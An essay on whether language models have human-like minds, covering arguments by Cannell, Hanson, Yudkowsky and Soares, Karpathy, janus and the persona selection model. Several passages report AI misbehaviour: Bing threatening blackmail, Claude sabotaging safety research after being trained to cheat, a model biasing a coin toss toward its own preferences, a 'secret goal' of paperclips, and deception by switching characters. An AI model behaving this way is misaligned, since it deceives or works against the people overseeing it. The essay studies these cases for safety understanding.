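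No real computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents the method as an attempt to meet two plausible requirements about computability, and shows that the attempt fails. But the critic's thought experiment needed only an imaginary computer with unlimited power. On such a computer, the method could have the same data and objective as people, and its Bayesian inference would be perfect. Yet it would work by testing every possible program, which is nothing like human thought. The critic concluded that Cannell could not infer from his three premises that the models' minds are like ours, and would have to examine the concepts inside the models and compare them with our own.

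Cannell answered that unlimited Solomonoff induction would recreate human brains. It runs all possible programs, and some of them simulate whole universes, including universes close to ours with people in them. Its predictions of human text in effect come from what these simulated people write. On this view, a perfect predictor of human writing would contain complete human minds.

The critic did not think Cannell's reply helped. People do not understand their friends by running exact simulations of them, let alone of the universe around them. And even if the system contained human minds, those minds would not necessarily make its plans. A weather service that could simulate the entire Earth would have simulated people in its computers, but it would still be a weather service. Cannell's reply shows that a perfect predictor would include something human-like, but leaves open whether the predictor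 as a whole would think like a person.

Cannell's claim about efficiency is a better defence. Brains and language models have limited computation, whereas Solomonoff induction can test every program. If limits on computation force learners towards similar solutions, Solomonoff induction is therefore not a counterexample. But this assumes that brains and networks face similar enough limits, and a network that reads a thousand lifetimes of text faces rather different ones from a child. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* is also still right that predicting something well does not imply having a similar structure to it.

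### Human-like does not mean safe

Cannell claims that language models' thoughts are not alien, so any danger the models pose must have another source. The critic took him to be arguing that the models would be safe. Cannell denied arguing this and pointed out that people think like people, yet are plainly not all aligned with one another or with humanity in general.

He used AIXI to argue that a mind could understand the world as people do without wanting what people want. AIXI is a theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction, with a reward function, which scores outcomes. Two AIXI agents with different reward functions would understand the world in exactly the same way, but might still try to kill each other.

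Cannell thinks distillation improves the odds of a good outcome. Human writing includes plans and moral judgements as well as facts, so a model that learns from it can pick up human values to some degree, and developers can influence which ones by choosing the text. But he regards AI as dangerous, "for we are dangerous". If AI causes human extinction, he expects it to happen through gradual economic competition from machines that do not age and can wait.

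### Hanson's argument from social roles

The economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs will be human-like because of the jobs they will do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, quotes Hanson as saying that people will design AIs "to think and act roughly like humans" so that they fit into "roughly-human-shaped social roles". An AI that works as a receptionist, for example, has to deal with impatient visitors and understand why the boss does not want to be disturbed. Hanson also expects laws and social incentives to restrain AIs as they restrain people. He accuses those who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating it with the suspicion people often feel towards outsiders.

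Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines a different route to human-like machines, in which emulations of human brains, or "ems", run the economy. An em is an upload, so it would be human-like whatever job it did. It would remember a childhood and might miss its family. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people but isn't a copy of any one of them, and on Hanson's argument it is human-like partly because its work requires it to be.

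Hanson has compared ems with language models on The Cognitive Revolution, an AI podcast. The conversation also included an analogy between human brains and legacy software, the old code that organisations keep running because it is hard to replace. In those terms, making an em is like moving an old program to a new machine with all its oddities intact, while training a language model is more like writing a new program by studying the old one's output.

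A job constrains what a worker produces more than how the worker thinks. Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title for people who did calculations. Electronic machines took over the work without coming to resemble those people. Jobs that involve dealing with people all day should push machines more towards human-like behaviour, but a machine may only need to act convincingly human to do them.

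Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the premise that developers will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the conclusion that AIs will have values like ours. He also thinks Hanson assumes too readily that legal and social incentives will keep protecting people if AIs hold most of the hard power. Laws against theft, for example, deter burglars because the police are stronger than the burglars.

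A reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson on this point, arguing that clever people could perhaps band together and overpower everyone else, but don't because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. AIs might be just as divided, in which case the law could still restrain each of them. Another reader replied that even if the AIs never united, the result for people might be much the same unless many of the AIs were reliably aligned.

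Hanson also thinks it is arbitrary to fear future AIs much more than future people. Human values have changed a great deal since ancient Greece, and he argues that this came mostly from competition and economic and technological change rather than careful reflection. If that continues, our distant descendants may have values very different from ours even without AI. Carlsmith takes the point about changing values seriously, but replies that if our descendants' values would still horrify us after careful thought, we have a reason to worry about them too.

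## The case that machine learning produces minds unlike ours

Some writers expect machine learning to normally produce strange minds. They point out that human minds are only a few of the minds that could exist, and that learning to predict people is different from being a person. Cannell and Pope, however, think that training on human output makes a strange mind unlikely.

### The space of possible minds

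In 1984 the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman published "The structure of the space of possible minds". Philip Ball (2022), who quotes the paper at length in *The Book of Minds*, explains that Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. Adults differ from infants, people differ from chimpanzees and mice, and machines differ from all of them and from each other. Sloman expected the space to have many gaps and extremes, and proposed describing each kind of mind by what it can and can't do. Shanahan (2018) points out in *The Space of Possible Minds* that the space also includes extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone could build.

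In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky draws a map of possible minds on which all of humanity fits into a tiny dot. Evolution rarely changes a part once many other parts depend on it, so living things have a lot in common. For example, animals and plants use essentially the same molecular machine, ATP synthase, to supply their cells with energy. AI designs need not share any inherited parts. Yudkowsky therefore compares having a word for "AI" to having a word for everything that isn't a duck.

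He also argues from the number of possible minds. If a trillion bits are enough to describe a mind, there are about $2^{10^{12}}$ possible descriptions, a number with some 300 billion digits. Most of them would describe nothing that works, but even a tiny fraction would be an enormous number of minds. Each of those minds is a possible counterexample to a claim that all minds do something, and a possible example for a claim that at least one does.

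Yudkowsky's main conclusion is that we shouldn't assume every AI will do something just because we would, or that none will just because we wouldn't. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrows one of Yudkowsky's examples of this mistake. The covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, and the artists apparently hadn't considered whether a giant insect would be attracted to a human. Bostrom adds that an AI's motives could be much less human than an alien's, because an alien would have evolved and so would probably want to eat and avoid injury.

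*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats all minds as software and proves that there are infinitely many, but training could still reach only a few of them. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay also objected that every English document uses the word "the", yet this doesn't make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than like a Russian play. Likewise, sharing a biological component with a petunia is little evidence of how similar our minds are to anything else's.

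Pope replies in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that few kinds of mind are practical to build. He also expects human minds to be spread widely among those few, because people's experiences vary a good deal and AI developers take much of their data from people. Still, the space of possible minds is large enough that anyone who expects human-like AI needs a reason. The obvious reason is that AI is trained on human text, and the disagreement is about whether that reason is a good one.

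### The actress and the drunks

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, written to accompany their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that learning to predict humans doesn't make a language model like them. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She has to know each of them as an individual, just as a language model has to predict particular words from everything that came before them. Nobody would expect this to make her drunk, even if she acted out what one of the drinkers would do next.

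Now suppose someone keeps adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, as training adjusts a network's weights. If an adjustment made her drunk, she would think sloppily and might mix up drunk Alice and drunk Carol. Her predictions would get worse, so the person adjusting her brain would learn to avoid that change. Similarly, if a language model's own processing became distorted while it predicted people's accounts of psychedelic drugs, it might predict that an English speaker would continue in Chinese.

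A small calculation shows why a predictor's state differs from that of anyone it predicts. Given the text so far, the probability of the next word is

$$P(\text{word}) = \sum_i P(\text{speaker } i) \times P(\text{word} \mid \text{speaker } i)$$

Suppose a transcript of the bar doesn't identify the next speaker, who is Alice with probability 0.6 and Carol with probability 0.4. Alice would begin with "another" half the time and Carol a tenth of the time. The best prediction for "another" is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, which matches neither woman's own probability of saying it. The predictor has to account for both women and weigh the evidence about which one is talking, which Alice doesn't have to do in order to speak as herself.

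Being drunk would obviously interfere with predicting people, but being angry might help. To predict what Alice will do when she is angry, people let part of themselves be angry and see how they would behave. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but say it works only because human brains share a basic design, so one can serve as a template for another. Benson-Tilsen's gemini modeling relies on the same fact. A language model starts training without a brain like Alice's and has to learn about a huge variety of people from scratch. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't expect the best solution to be for the model to become angry and then consult its own anger.

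They also argue that reasoning well about a complicated event doesn't usually involve simulating it in detail. A doctor can predict that a patient's fever will break by Thursday without simulating the patient's immune system. Even when simulating something is the best way to predict it, the predictor doesn't usually become that thing.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that we shouldn't expect current methods to produce anything like a human mental state by default, not that no machine could ever have one. Their claim is also limited because they discuss an AI trained purely to predict human text, whereas developers now go on to train models for other things, such as solving maths problems. They say that if a company deliberately trains a model to behave like a human, it takes a further argument to show that the model's internal workings become human-like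 too.

Elsewhere in the same piece they are less cautious. They imagine a company that trains an AI only on humanity's kindest words, until it speaks so beautifully that they themselves might cry. They write that the kindness "wouldn't be real". The actress argument supports only the weaker claim that we have no good reason to expect the kindness to be real.

### Logs of human thought

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* reaches a similar conclusion. It disputes the common description of language models as trained on human thoughts, arguing that they learn from something more like logs of those thoughts, and that a log can leave out most of what produced it.

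The author imagines a model trained only on the logs of computer programs. A person asked for the next line of a log might work out what the program does and run it in their head, or might remember thousands of similar logs and fill in the gap. The author expects a language model to do something closer to filling in the gap, though part of the network could conceivably reconstruct the program and run a few steps. Even a person who runs the program mentally doesn't translate it into machine code and execute the instructions one at a time, as the computer does.

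Another hypothetical model learns from a long series of brain scans instead of text. The author allows that such a model might mimic people better than today's models do, and that parts of its structure might resemble a brain's. The objection is therefore compatible with learning something about a mind from its traces. It depends on how much of the process the traces record, and text records less than a detailed scan would.

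The author offers another explanation for the human-like mistakes that Cannell cites as evidence. Suppose a transcript shows someone setting a variable to 3 in the programming language Python, the computer displaying its value as 4, and the person asking for the value again. No prediction of the next output is clearly right, because either the computer is faulty or the transcript is not genuine. A person and a model of roughly equal ability may make similar guesses here for quite different reasons, so similar errors are weak evidence of similar thinking.

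One commenter disagreed, comparing the models' behaviour to people's snap judgements. The commenter said GPT-4 played chess less like a careful novice than like a grandmaster who was blindfolded, slightly drunk and short of time. The commenter also proposed an experiment. Researchers would create an artificial sequence with some hidden regularity, play it to a person as sound, feed it to a network as tokens, and see whether both were surprised in the same places. No human would have written the sequence, so the network could not have copied its mistakes from people. The author agreed that such experiments could be informative, but doubted that any comparison of errors would be convincing without examining the mechanisms behind them.

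The post covers only how a model chooses its next token. It deliberately excludes chains of written reasoning, which now account for much of what leading models can do. A model could choose each token by an unfamiliar method and still write an argument whose steps a person would recognise.

### Animals and ghosts

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy bases his case on what shaped each kind of mind. In an October 2025 interview, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he said that brains "just came from a very different process" and suggested thinking of language models as ghosts or spirits instead of animals. He set out the comparison a month later in *The space of minds* (2025).

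Animals have to keep a body alive in a dangerous world. Natural selection gave them fear, anger and disgust to help them survive, along with drives for status, dominance and reproduction. Social animals also spend much of their brainpower on one another, forming bonds and alliances and working out who is a friend. An animal's abilities also have to be fairly general, because it may face almost any problem and failing at one can kill it.

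Language models get most of their training signal from imitating human text, so Karpathy calls them shape-shifters that can imitate any part of their data. Reinforcement learning then trains them to guess which task they have been set and collect the reward. Companies also test different versions on many users and keep the ones that bring people back, which favours flattery. Nothing in this process eliminates a model for failing at a simple task, so Karpathy expects models to be jagged, meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder. His example is counting the letter r in "strawberry", which models that could write programs got wrong.

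Karpathy mentions other differences. Brains keep learning throughout life, whereas a typical language model starts each conversation from the same fixed weights. But he thinks the pressures matter most, because they determine what each kind of mind becomes as it improves. If he is right, better engineering will not make language models more human-like unless developers also change what they select for. He thinks they should, and according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he wants developers to make these ghosts more like animals over time.

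The comparison is more persuasive about motives than about concepts. Nothing in a language model's training threatens it with starvation, so it has no obvious reason to feel hunger. It may still understand hunger and how hungry people behave quite well, because people write about it so much. Different pressures can also produce similar traits. A courtier flatters the king to keep his position, and a chatbot may flatter its users because flattery scored well in training. People can recognise the behaviour in both, but the courtier also has a family to protect and a limit to the humiliation he will accept, which help others predict when he will stop. Karpathy himself calls the picture muddled, because the models' habits are still rooted in human writing.

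### Alien children on a human internet

If a mind's history matters more than the text it learns from, an intelligent alien might be more like us than a language model is. Cannell and his opponent discussed alien children who grow up on Earth with human media. This example separates two things that always go together in people, a brain shaped by evolution and an upbringing in human culture.

Cannell's opponent thought the children would be closer to us than language models are, because they would have evolved brains as well as the same culture. One could add that they would have bodies that get tired and hurt, and would grow up depending on whoever looked after them.

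Cannell, who expected AI minds to be mostly human, thinks of minds as software that comes from culture. On this view, the choice is between human software running on computer chips and human software running on alien brains. He declined to say which would be closer to us, since neither would be very alien.

Cannell supported this with the example of children from isolated societies who grow up in a distant, technologically advanced one and adopt its ways. But those children have human brains, so the example shows only how much culture can change when the brain design stays the same.

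*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* describes a thought experiment in which aliens train a language model on their own internet. The model should resemble the aliens if culture determines how a mind works, but if the design of the learner matters more, it should be much like our own language models, with different vocabulary. The author also allows that the thought experiment may have no interesting answer, because all sufficiently capable minds might think in much the same way.

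The answer may also depend on the kind of likeness. A language model could easily write a more convincing wedding speech than an alien child, so it would be closer to us in behaviour. The child might differ from us in some of its concepts, such as how it groups colours, because its eyes detect ultraviolet light. Yet it might get bored during the speeches, sneak off and worry about being caught, which would make it more like us in the processes behind its behaviour. Cannell's opponent has the better argument about motives and bodily feelings, because a mind that lacks them can learn about them from television but may not acquire them that way. Cannell's view is more plausible for knowledge and habits of reasoning, much of which people also learn from others.

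### Does the actress argument work?

One objection to comparing a language model to an actress is that an actress has her own opinions and ambitions before she takes a role, and she returns to her own life after the show. A network starts training with random weights, so it has no earlier self to return to. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, makes this objection. The pessimist says that a model of a nice person wouldn't take control of the AI, any more than your beliefs about what your boss wants take control of your brain. The optimist replies that a language model is itself the model, not an agent that has one.

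This objection doesn't affect the step about adjusting the actress's brain, because that step doesn't depend on there being an earlier self. The part of the network that keeps track of Alice and Carol has to keep working properly while it predicts them, however it arose. But this shows only that the predictor isn't drunk, and a sober human like the actress can be very good at predicting drunk people. To conclude that the predictor is alien, Yudkowsky and Soares also need their claim that networks and brains have very different designs, which Cannell and Pope dispute.

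Drunkenness may also be a misleading example. In the dialogue, the optimist objects that the same argument would show that a network can predict the answers to arithmetic problems without doing arithmetic. Her example is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 7 = 3. Researchers have trained small networks on such problems, and one solution the networks found places the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. These add up to 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, which is 3 o'clock. The network predicts the sums by performing a version of the calculation. The pessimist answers that an arithmetic problem has one right answer and nothing else to keep track of, whereas someone predicting a drunk has to know everything the drunk knows and much more.

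Anger seems to fall somewhere in between. Suppose there are 100 things that make people angry and 100 things that angry people do. A network could learn all 10,000 combinations separately. Or it could learn that each provocation raises a single quantity, which makes each reaction more likely, and this takes only 200 connections. Real anger is messier, but training should favor such shortcuts when a network has limited capacity. A quantity that rises with insults and leads to retaliation functions partly like anger, even if the network didn't start with a brain like Alice's.

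Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) compares a model to a method actor, who has to get inside a character's head, and reports that emotion-related patterns in one model influence what it does. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) counters that these patterns change the model's output but do not cause the wider reorganisation of attention and motivation that emotions cause in animals.

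Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this and say that the network represents Alice's anger without being angry itself, just as a computer can simulate a storm without getting wet. The comparison is weaker when the network also acts on its predictions. If a model controls somebody's email and predicts that an angry assistant would send an insulting reply, it may send that reply, which would insult the recipient whether or not anything behind the prediction was angry.

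Safety therefore depends on whether something other than the character chooses the actions. A model can look back at its own internal activity from earlier in the text, as Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, and training could also store plans in the weights. Some critics of the actress argument overlook this when they doubt that a hidden planner could get much done. They argue that a network computes one token at a time, so the planner would have to start scheming afresh at each one. Still, a network that has only learned to predict text gains little from long-term plans of its own. Reinforcement learning on long tasks makes such plans more useful to it.

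Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. The optimist in the dialogue similarly asks what the actress argument predicts. She accepts that training can instil the wrong goal. One program learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it still went to the right-hand end when the coin was somewhere else. But putting the coin in random places in a few per cent of the training games fixed this. The pessimist replies that the failures that matter may not appear in a safe test. A con man who repays a five-dollar loan may only be hoping for a larger one.

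## The view that a non-human network plays human-like characters

On the fourth view in the debate, the character a network plays can be human-like, much as Hamlet is, but we shouldn't assume that the network itself is. In the same way, an actress can play a drunk while she is sober.

### Simulators and role play

The pseudonymous writer janus gave this idea its best-known early form in "Simulators" (2022), an essay about networks trained only to predict text. janus called such a network a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra, and compared the two to the laws of physics and the things that obey them. The same laws govern a student who fails an exam and one who passes, so neither result measures the laws. Likewise, a network can write a foolish character from one prompt and a clever one from another, so a foolish character doesn't show the limit of the network's ability.

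Predictive training doesn't reward a model for what happens to the characters in a text. janus therefore argued that a good predictor could simulate characters with any goals and any level of competence, without sharing those goals. It would write a villain's defeat as readily as the villain's plan. This argument doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which does reward outcomes.

According to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), a chatbot gets its character from hidden text that the developer inserts before the conversation starts. This text describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The network continues the document, and the most plausible continuation is whatever such an assistant would say. But a long conversation can outweigh the short description. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened one user with blackmail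 and told another it was in love. On this account, the conversations had come to resemble familiar stories about rogue machines and rejected lovers, and the network continued them the way such stories usually go.

The network is more like an improviser who hasn't settled on a role than an actor, who usually studies one role in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person asked to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, but a chatbot may pick nothing and just give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, the chatbot might say the object was a lemon, and if made to generate that reply again, it might say a banana. The network similarly keeps many possible characters open at once, and each line of the conversation rules some of them out. A chatbot that can write private notes could avoid this in the game by recording its object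 at the start.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice underneath, but they were writing about pre-trained networks. They also accept that the difference between acting for oneself and playing someone who does so matters less once the chatbot can send emails.

### The persona selection model

Commercial assistants also go through a great deal of post-training. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues proposed the persona selection model, an account of what this training does to the characters. They don't claim the idea is original.

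The account starts with pre-training, in which a network learns a large range of characters from novels, speeches and web forums, including fictional robots. Developers then give it a dialogue between a user and an assistant. At this point the network has many hypotheses about the assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example, in which the assistant gives reply $y$ to input $x$, is evidence about which hypothesis is right. One can write this as Bayes' rule:

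$$P(c \mid x, y) = \frac{P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)}{\sum_{k} P(k)\,P(y \mid x, k)}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability, before the example, that the assistant is character $c$, and $P(y \mid x, c)$ is the probability that this character would give that reply. The sum runs over all candidate characters $k$.

Suppose the network gives a conscientious assistant a probability of 0.99 and a malicious one 0.01. It then trains on an example in which the assistant, unasked, adds a security hole to someone's program. If the conscientious assistant would do this once in 1,000 times and the malicious one half the time, the probability of the malicious character becomes

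$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.83$$

Real training adjusts the weights in small steps and doesn't carry out this calculation, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

Post-training leaves a narrower range of characters, and the conversation narrows it further. If a user pastes in dozens of examples of the assistant obeying harmful requests, those examples are strong evidence that this assistant obeys them. Post-training can also teach skills that no character in the original text had, such as the exact commands for a piece of software. According to Marks and colleagues, the network then learns that the assistant is someone who knows those commands.

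### Why cheating spread to other behaviour

Anthropic found that when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Marks and colleagues explain this by arguing that a person who cheats on coding tasks might well be subversive or malicious, so the training makes those traits more likely in the assistant, and the traits then affect its behavior on other tasks.

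The explanation also accounts for why explicitly asking the model to cheat during training kept it from becoming malicious in general, even though it still learned to cheat. A conscientious assistant and a malicious one would both cheat on request, so training on these examples no longer favours the malicious one. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

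Other researchers have found similar effects. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38. Another model, trained to talk like the good Terminator of the second film, behaved like the evil one when told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set. A model can also learn to play a character from a description alone. After training on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so, a model answered in German when told to be Pangolin.

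In the online discussion of the persona selection model, one reader complained that the model could have explained the opposite results just as well. If training on insecure code had left a model harmless, someone could have said that it had taken on the character of a poor programmer, since most people who write insecure code mean no harm and don't know better. A co-author replied that the training examples looked much worse than ordinary mistakes. About a sixth of them inserted, unprompted, a command that gives every user full access to a file. The co-author added that malicious behaviour remains fairly rare in these models, and that the increase over the original model is what needs explaining. The reader admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away, but still thought that predictions made in advance would be more valuable.

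### Human habits and reused patterns

Assistants also describe themselves in ways that suit a human character better than a computer program. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro.

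Some of the characters come from stories about machines. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the opening of its private reasoning, which included an unfinished sentence about not revealing its "secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in post-training encouraged that goal. One reader pointed out that the available characters therefore need not be human-like, and that they include the Tooth Fairy and perhaps automated weather stations.

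A phrase like "our ancestors" could also be a habit of wording with no character behind it, so studies of the networks' internal activity are better evidence. Researchers found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active both when the assistant faced an ethical dilemma and when the model processed stories about people facing one. Another team found a "toxic persona" pattern in versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after narrow training. This pattern also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by steering with it.

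Many of these patterns appear well before post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that base models, which have had only pre-training, encode emotion as detectably as post-trained models do. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found patterns for four character traits in the language model OLMo-3 within the first 0.22% of its pre-training. In most cases, these early patterns could still steer the finished assistant. Post-training changed how strongly the model expressed the traits but did not erase the patterns.

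However, Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find it easier to interpret patterns left over from pre-training than new ones. If so, post-training will look more like selection among existing patterns than it is. Some patterns appear only after post-training, including ones for refusing requests, though in one study these new patterns made up less than 1% of the total.

### Later tests

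Experiments published since the persona selection model give it mixed support. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another. In 100 of the stories, the helper responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice while staying friendly. An automated tester then asked the assistant for advice on new subjects, such as medicine and home safety. The assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the tester became insulting partway through, and in none where the tester stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with an insulting tester.

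The assistant learned more from characters who resembled it. In one set of stories, helpful people started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive people talked about crows. The assistant was more likely to pick up the habit of talking about bees. Models instructed to be unhelpful picked up more from the unhelpful characters. The assistant also copied people from elite universities such as Yale more than otherwise identical people from less prestigious ones.

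These results suggest that networks organise behaviour by character. But they fit poorly with the idea that training examples work as evidence about the assistant in particular, because a story about a vengeful man is not evidence of how an AI behaves. *Story Imprinting* therefore notes a possible conflict with the persona selection model. Traits seem to spread between similar characters more easily than a careful reader of the stories would expect.

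*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives more direct evidence for the role of pre-training. Researchers put a character with a written constitution into the pre-training text, then removed from post-training all examples that cited certain articles of that constitution. The finished assistant still cited those articles, which a model without the special pre-training never did. But misbehaviour fell only when the post-training examples matched the character.

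*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) examines how much of an assistant's behaviour one can work out from its base model. One test involves an assistant with secret instructions to love owls and convey this love in everything it writes. If post-training only selects and refines a character, the base model should already be able to recognise one like this.

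### Reasoning about the assistant as a person

Marks and colleagues recommend thinking about the assistant's psychology much as one would a person's. The network models the assistant's beliefs and aims as it does any other character's, so someone who understands those beliefs and aims can predict how the assistant will act in new situations. For example, an assistant that dislikes answering harmful questions will probably also dislike the idea of being retrained to answer them.

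Proponents of this view apply the same reasoning to training. They say developers should consider what a reply would suggest about a person who gave it, as well as whether it is the desired reply. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep its instructions confidential. It could train the assistant to say that it has no instructions, or to say that it can't disclose them. Either reply would do this, but the first is a lie and may teach the network that the assistant is a liar. Similarly, if a warm and friendly assistant is trained to always deny having emotions, the network may learn that the assistant is hiding them.

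Based on this view, Marks and colleagues suggest generally treating the assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does. Otherwise, a network might portray it as someone who resents mistreatment and takes revenge. They also want developers to add stories about admirable AIs to the training text, since existing fiction offers models like HAL 9000 and the Terminator. *Story Imprinting* suggests that the human characters in such stories could matter too.

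### What else might drive behaviour

All this advice works best if the character determines what the system does. Marks and colleagues are unsure how far it does, and describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, which wears the assistant as a mask and has alien goals of its own. At the other, it is like a computer's operating system, which runs the character but has no goals.

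An intermediate possibility is that post-training might create a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The user would be deceived either way, but in the second case neither character would have lied. A reader proposed testing whether a detector trained on characters' lies would also flag deception by switching. If it didn't, developers who monitored only the character's honesty could miss this kind of deception.

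Outside ordinary dialogues, post-trained models mostly behave like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. This counts against a shoggoth with a constant purpose. But the assistant's preferences can also affect text outside its own lines. In another experiment, researchers wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it strongly dislikes, and had the model finish the user's sentence. In one version, the model wrote that the coin landed on the side for the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. The bias appeared in many of the 50 versions, while the base model usually gave each side about an even chance.

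A neutral simulator would have no reason to rig the toss. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network itself may have acquired the assistant's preferences, or that the assistant's traits may have spread to other characters, including the user. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Marks and colleagues also leave open whether longer post-training will make this view less accurate. Reinforcement learning can produce skilled behaviour without any characters to draw on, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from scratch. But a network that can already play a competent assistant may find it easier to adapt that character than to develop something new, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and arms. Developers substantially increased post-training in 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find that the view had become less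 accurate.

*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers respond less to instructions to adopt a persona than models trained on examples or by distillation. Such training may weaken the role of characters, or it may fix one character more firmly.

### Whether the character is only a surface

Some critics think the character explains too little of an assistant's behaviour. Assistants make mistakes that no ordinary person would make, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 once confirmed in its private reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then changed its answer again. Marks and colleagues reply that the character is limited by the network that writes it, just as a brilliant chemist in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C if the novelist believes it. This is reasonable, but it makes the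 theory harder to test, because human-like behaviour counts in its favour while strange behaviour can be attributed to the network's poor portrayal of the character.

One reader found "astonishingly human-like" an exaggeration, because an assistant can write a whole file of code in one go without getting tired or bored, and then start the next session with no memory of it. The same reader expected the model in the thought experiment, trained on an alien internet, to have more in common with our models than our models have with us. Another reader replied that a model trained only on the writings of *Star Trek*'s Klingons might learn the same chemistry, but couldn't predict how a human would respond to a moral dilemma.

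*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true for now, but argues that part of how a model reasons has nothing to do with characters. A model can reach a better answer by producing one, writing "wait", producing another and choosing the best. A friendly character affects which answers come up and which one the model chooses. If a baby is between a robot and the coffee machine, for example, a friendly robot will not choose to kick the baby aside. But reinforcement learning also improves this process of searching for answers, and may eventually make the system far more intelligent than any character in its training text. The author doubts that the assistant would then develop as a good person would, because people don't form their values by doing endless maths and programming problems for rewards.

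One commenter replied that people who wanted to enhance their own intelligence would have no kind, superintelligent examples to follow either. Another expected the assistant's motives to stay much the same as it became more capable, because it would never have to guess afresh what a superintelligence would do. This commenter was more worried about a character that had been resentful all along and stopped hiding it once it had power.

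Safety depends heavily on which view is right. According to *are we aligning the model or just its mask*, if only the character has goals, better human feedback could do much to produce a truly aligned model. Inconsistent feedback would still be a problem, because it could leave the network with several different versions of the assistant. But if the network is a shoggoth with its own goals, even a perfectly consistent character would offer little protection.

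### Whether network and character can be separated

Other critics object to drawing such a sharp line between the network and the characters it plays. In the discussion, a reader described an example from *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI. Pre-training gives a network flexible circuitry for imitating authors, and post-training fixes its settings to those of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Further training on long tasks then distorts that identity. The assistant may come to think that a convenient turn of phrase doesn't count as dishonest, or start to value resources that it once sought only to help.

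One of the persona selection model's authors asked whether these goals would be the assistant's or the network's. The reader answered that they would be the assistant's, but that the distinction was breaking down because the network was by this stage no longer just a text predictor. The two agreed that something descended from the assistant would remain, but would look less and less like any character in the original training text. In that case, no alien mind would be playing the assistant, but knowing about people might still be of little help in predicting what the assistant did.

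Adele Lopez thinks that post-training already does "something much weirder" than selecting a character. Another commenter found the persona selection model a poor fit for assistants whose developers deliberately train their character. A novelist can switch between characters, but an assistant's developers may spend months training the network to play one. Janus's comparison with physics works best before that training, when the same network will play any character. Once the network's output reflects the assistant's preferences even when it is writing the user's lines, some of what we call the character has become part of the network.

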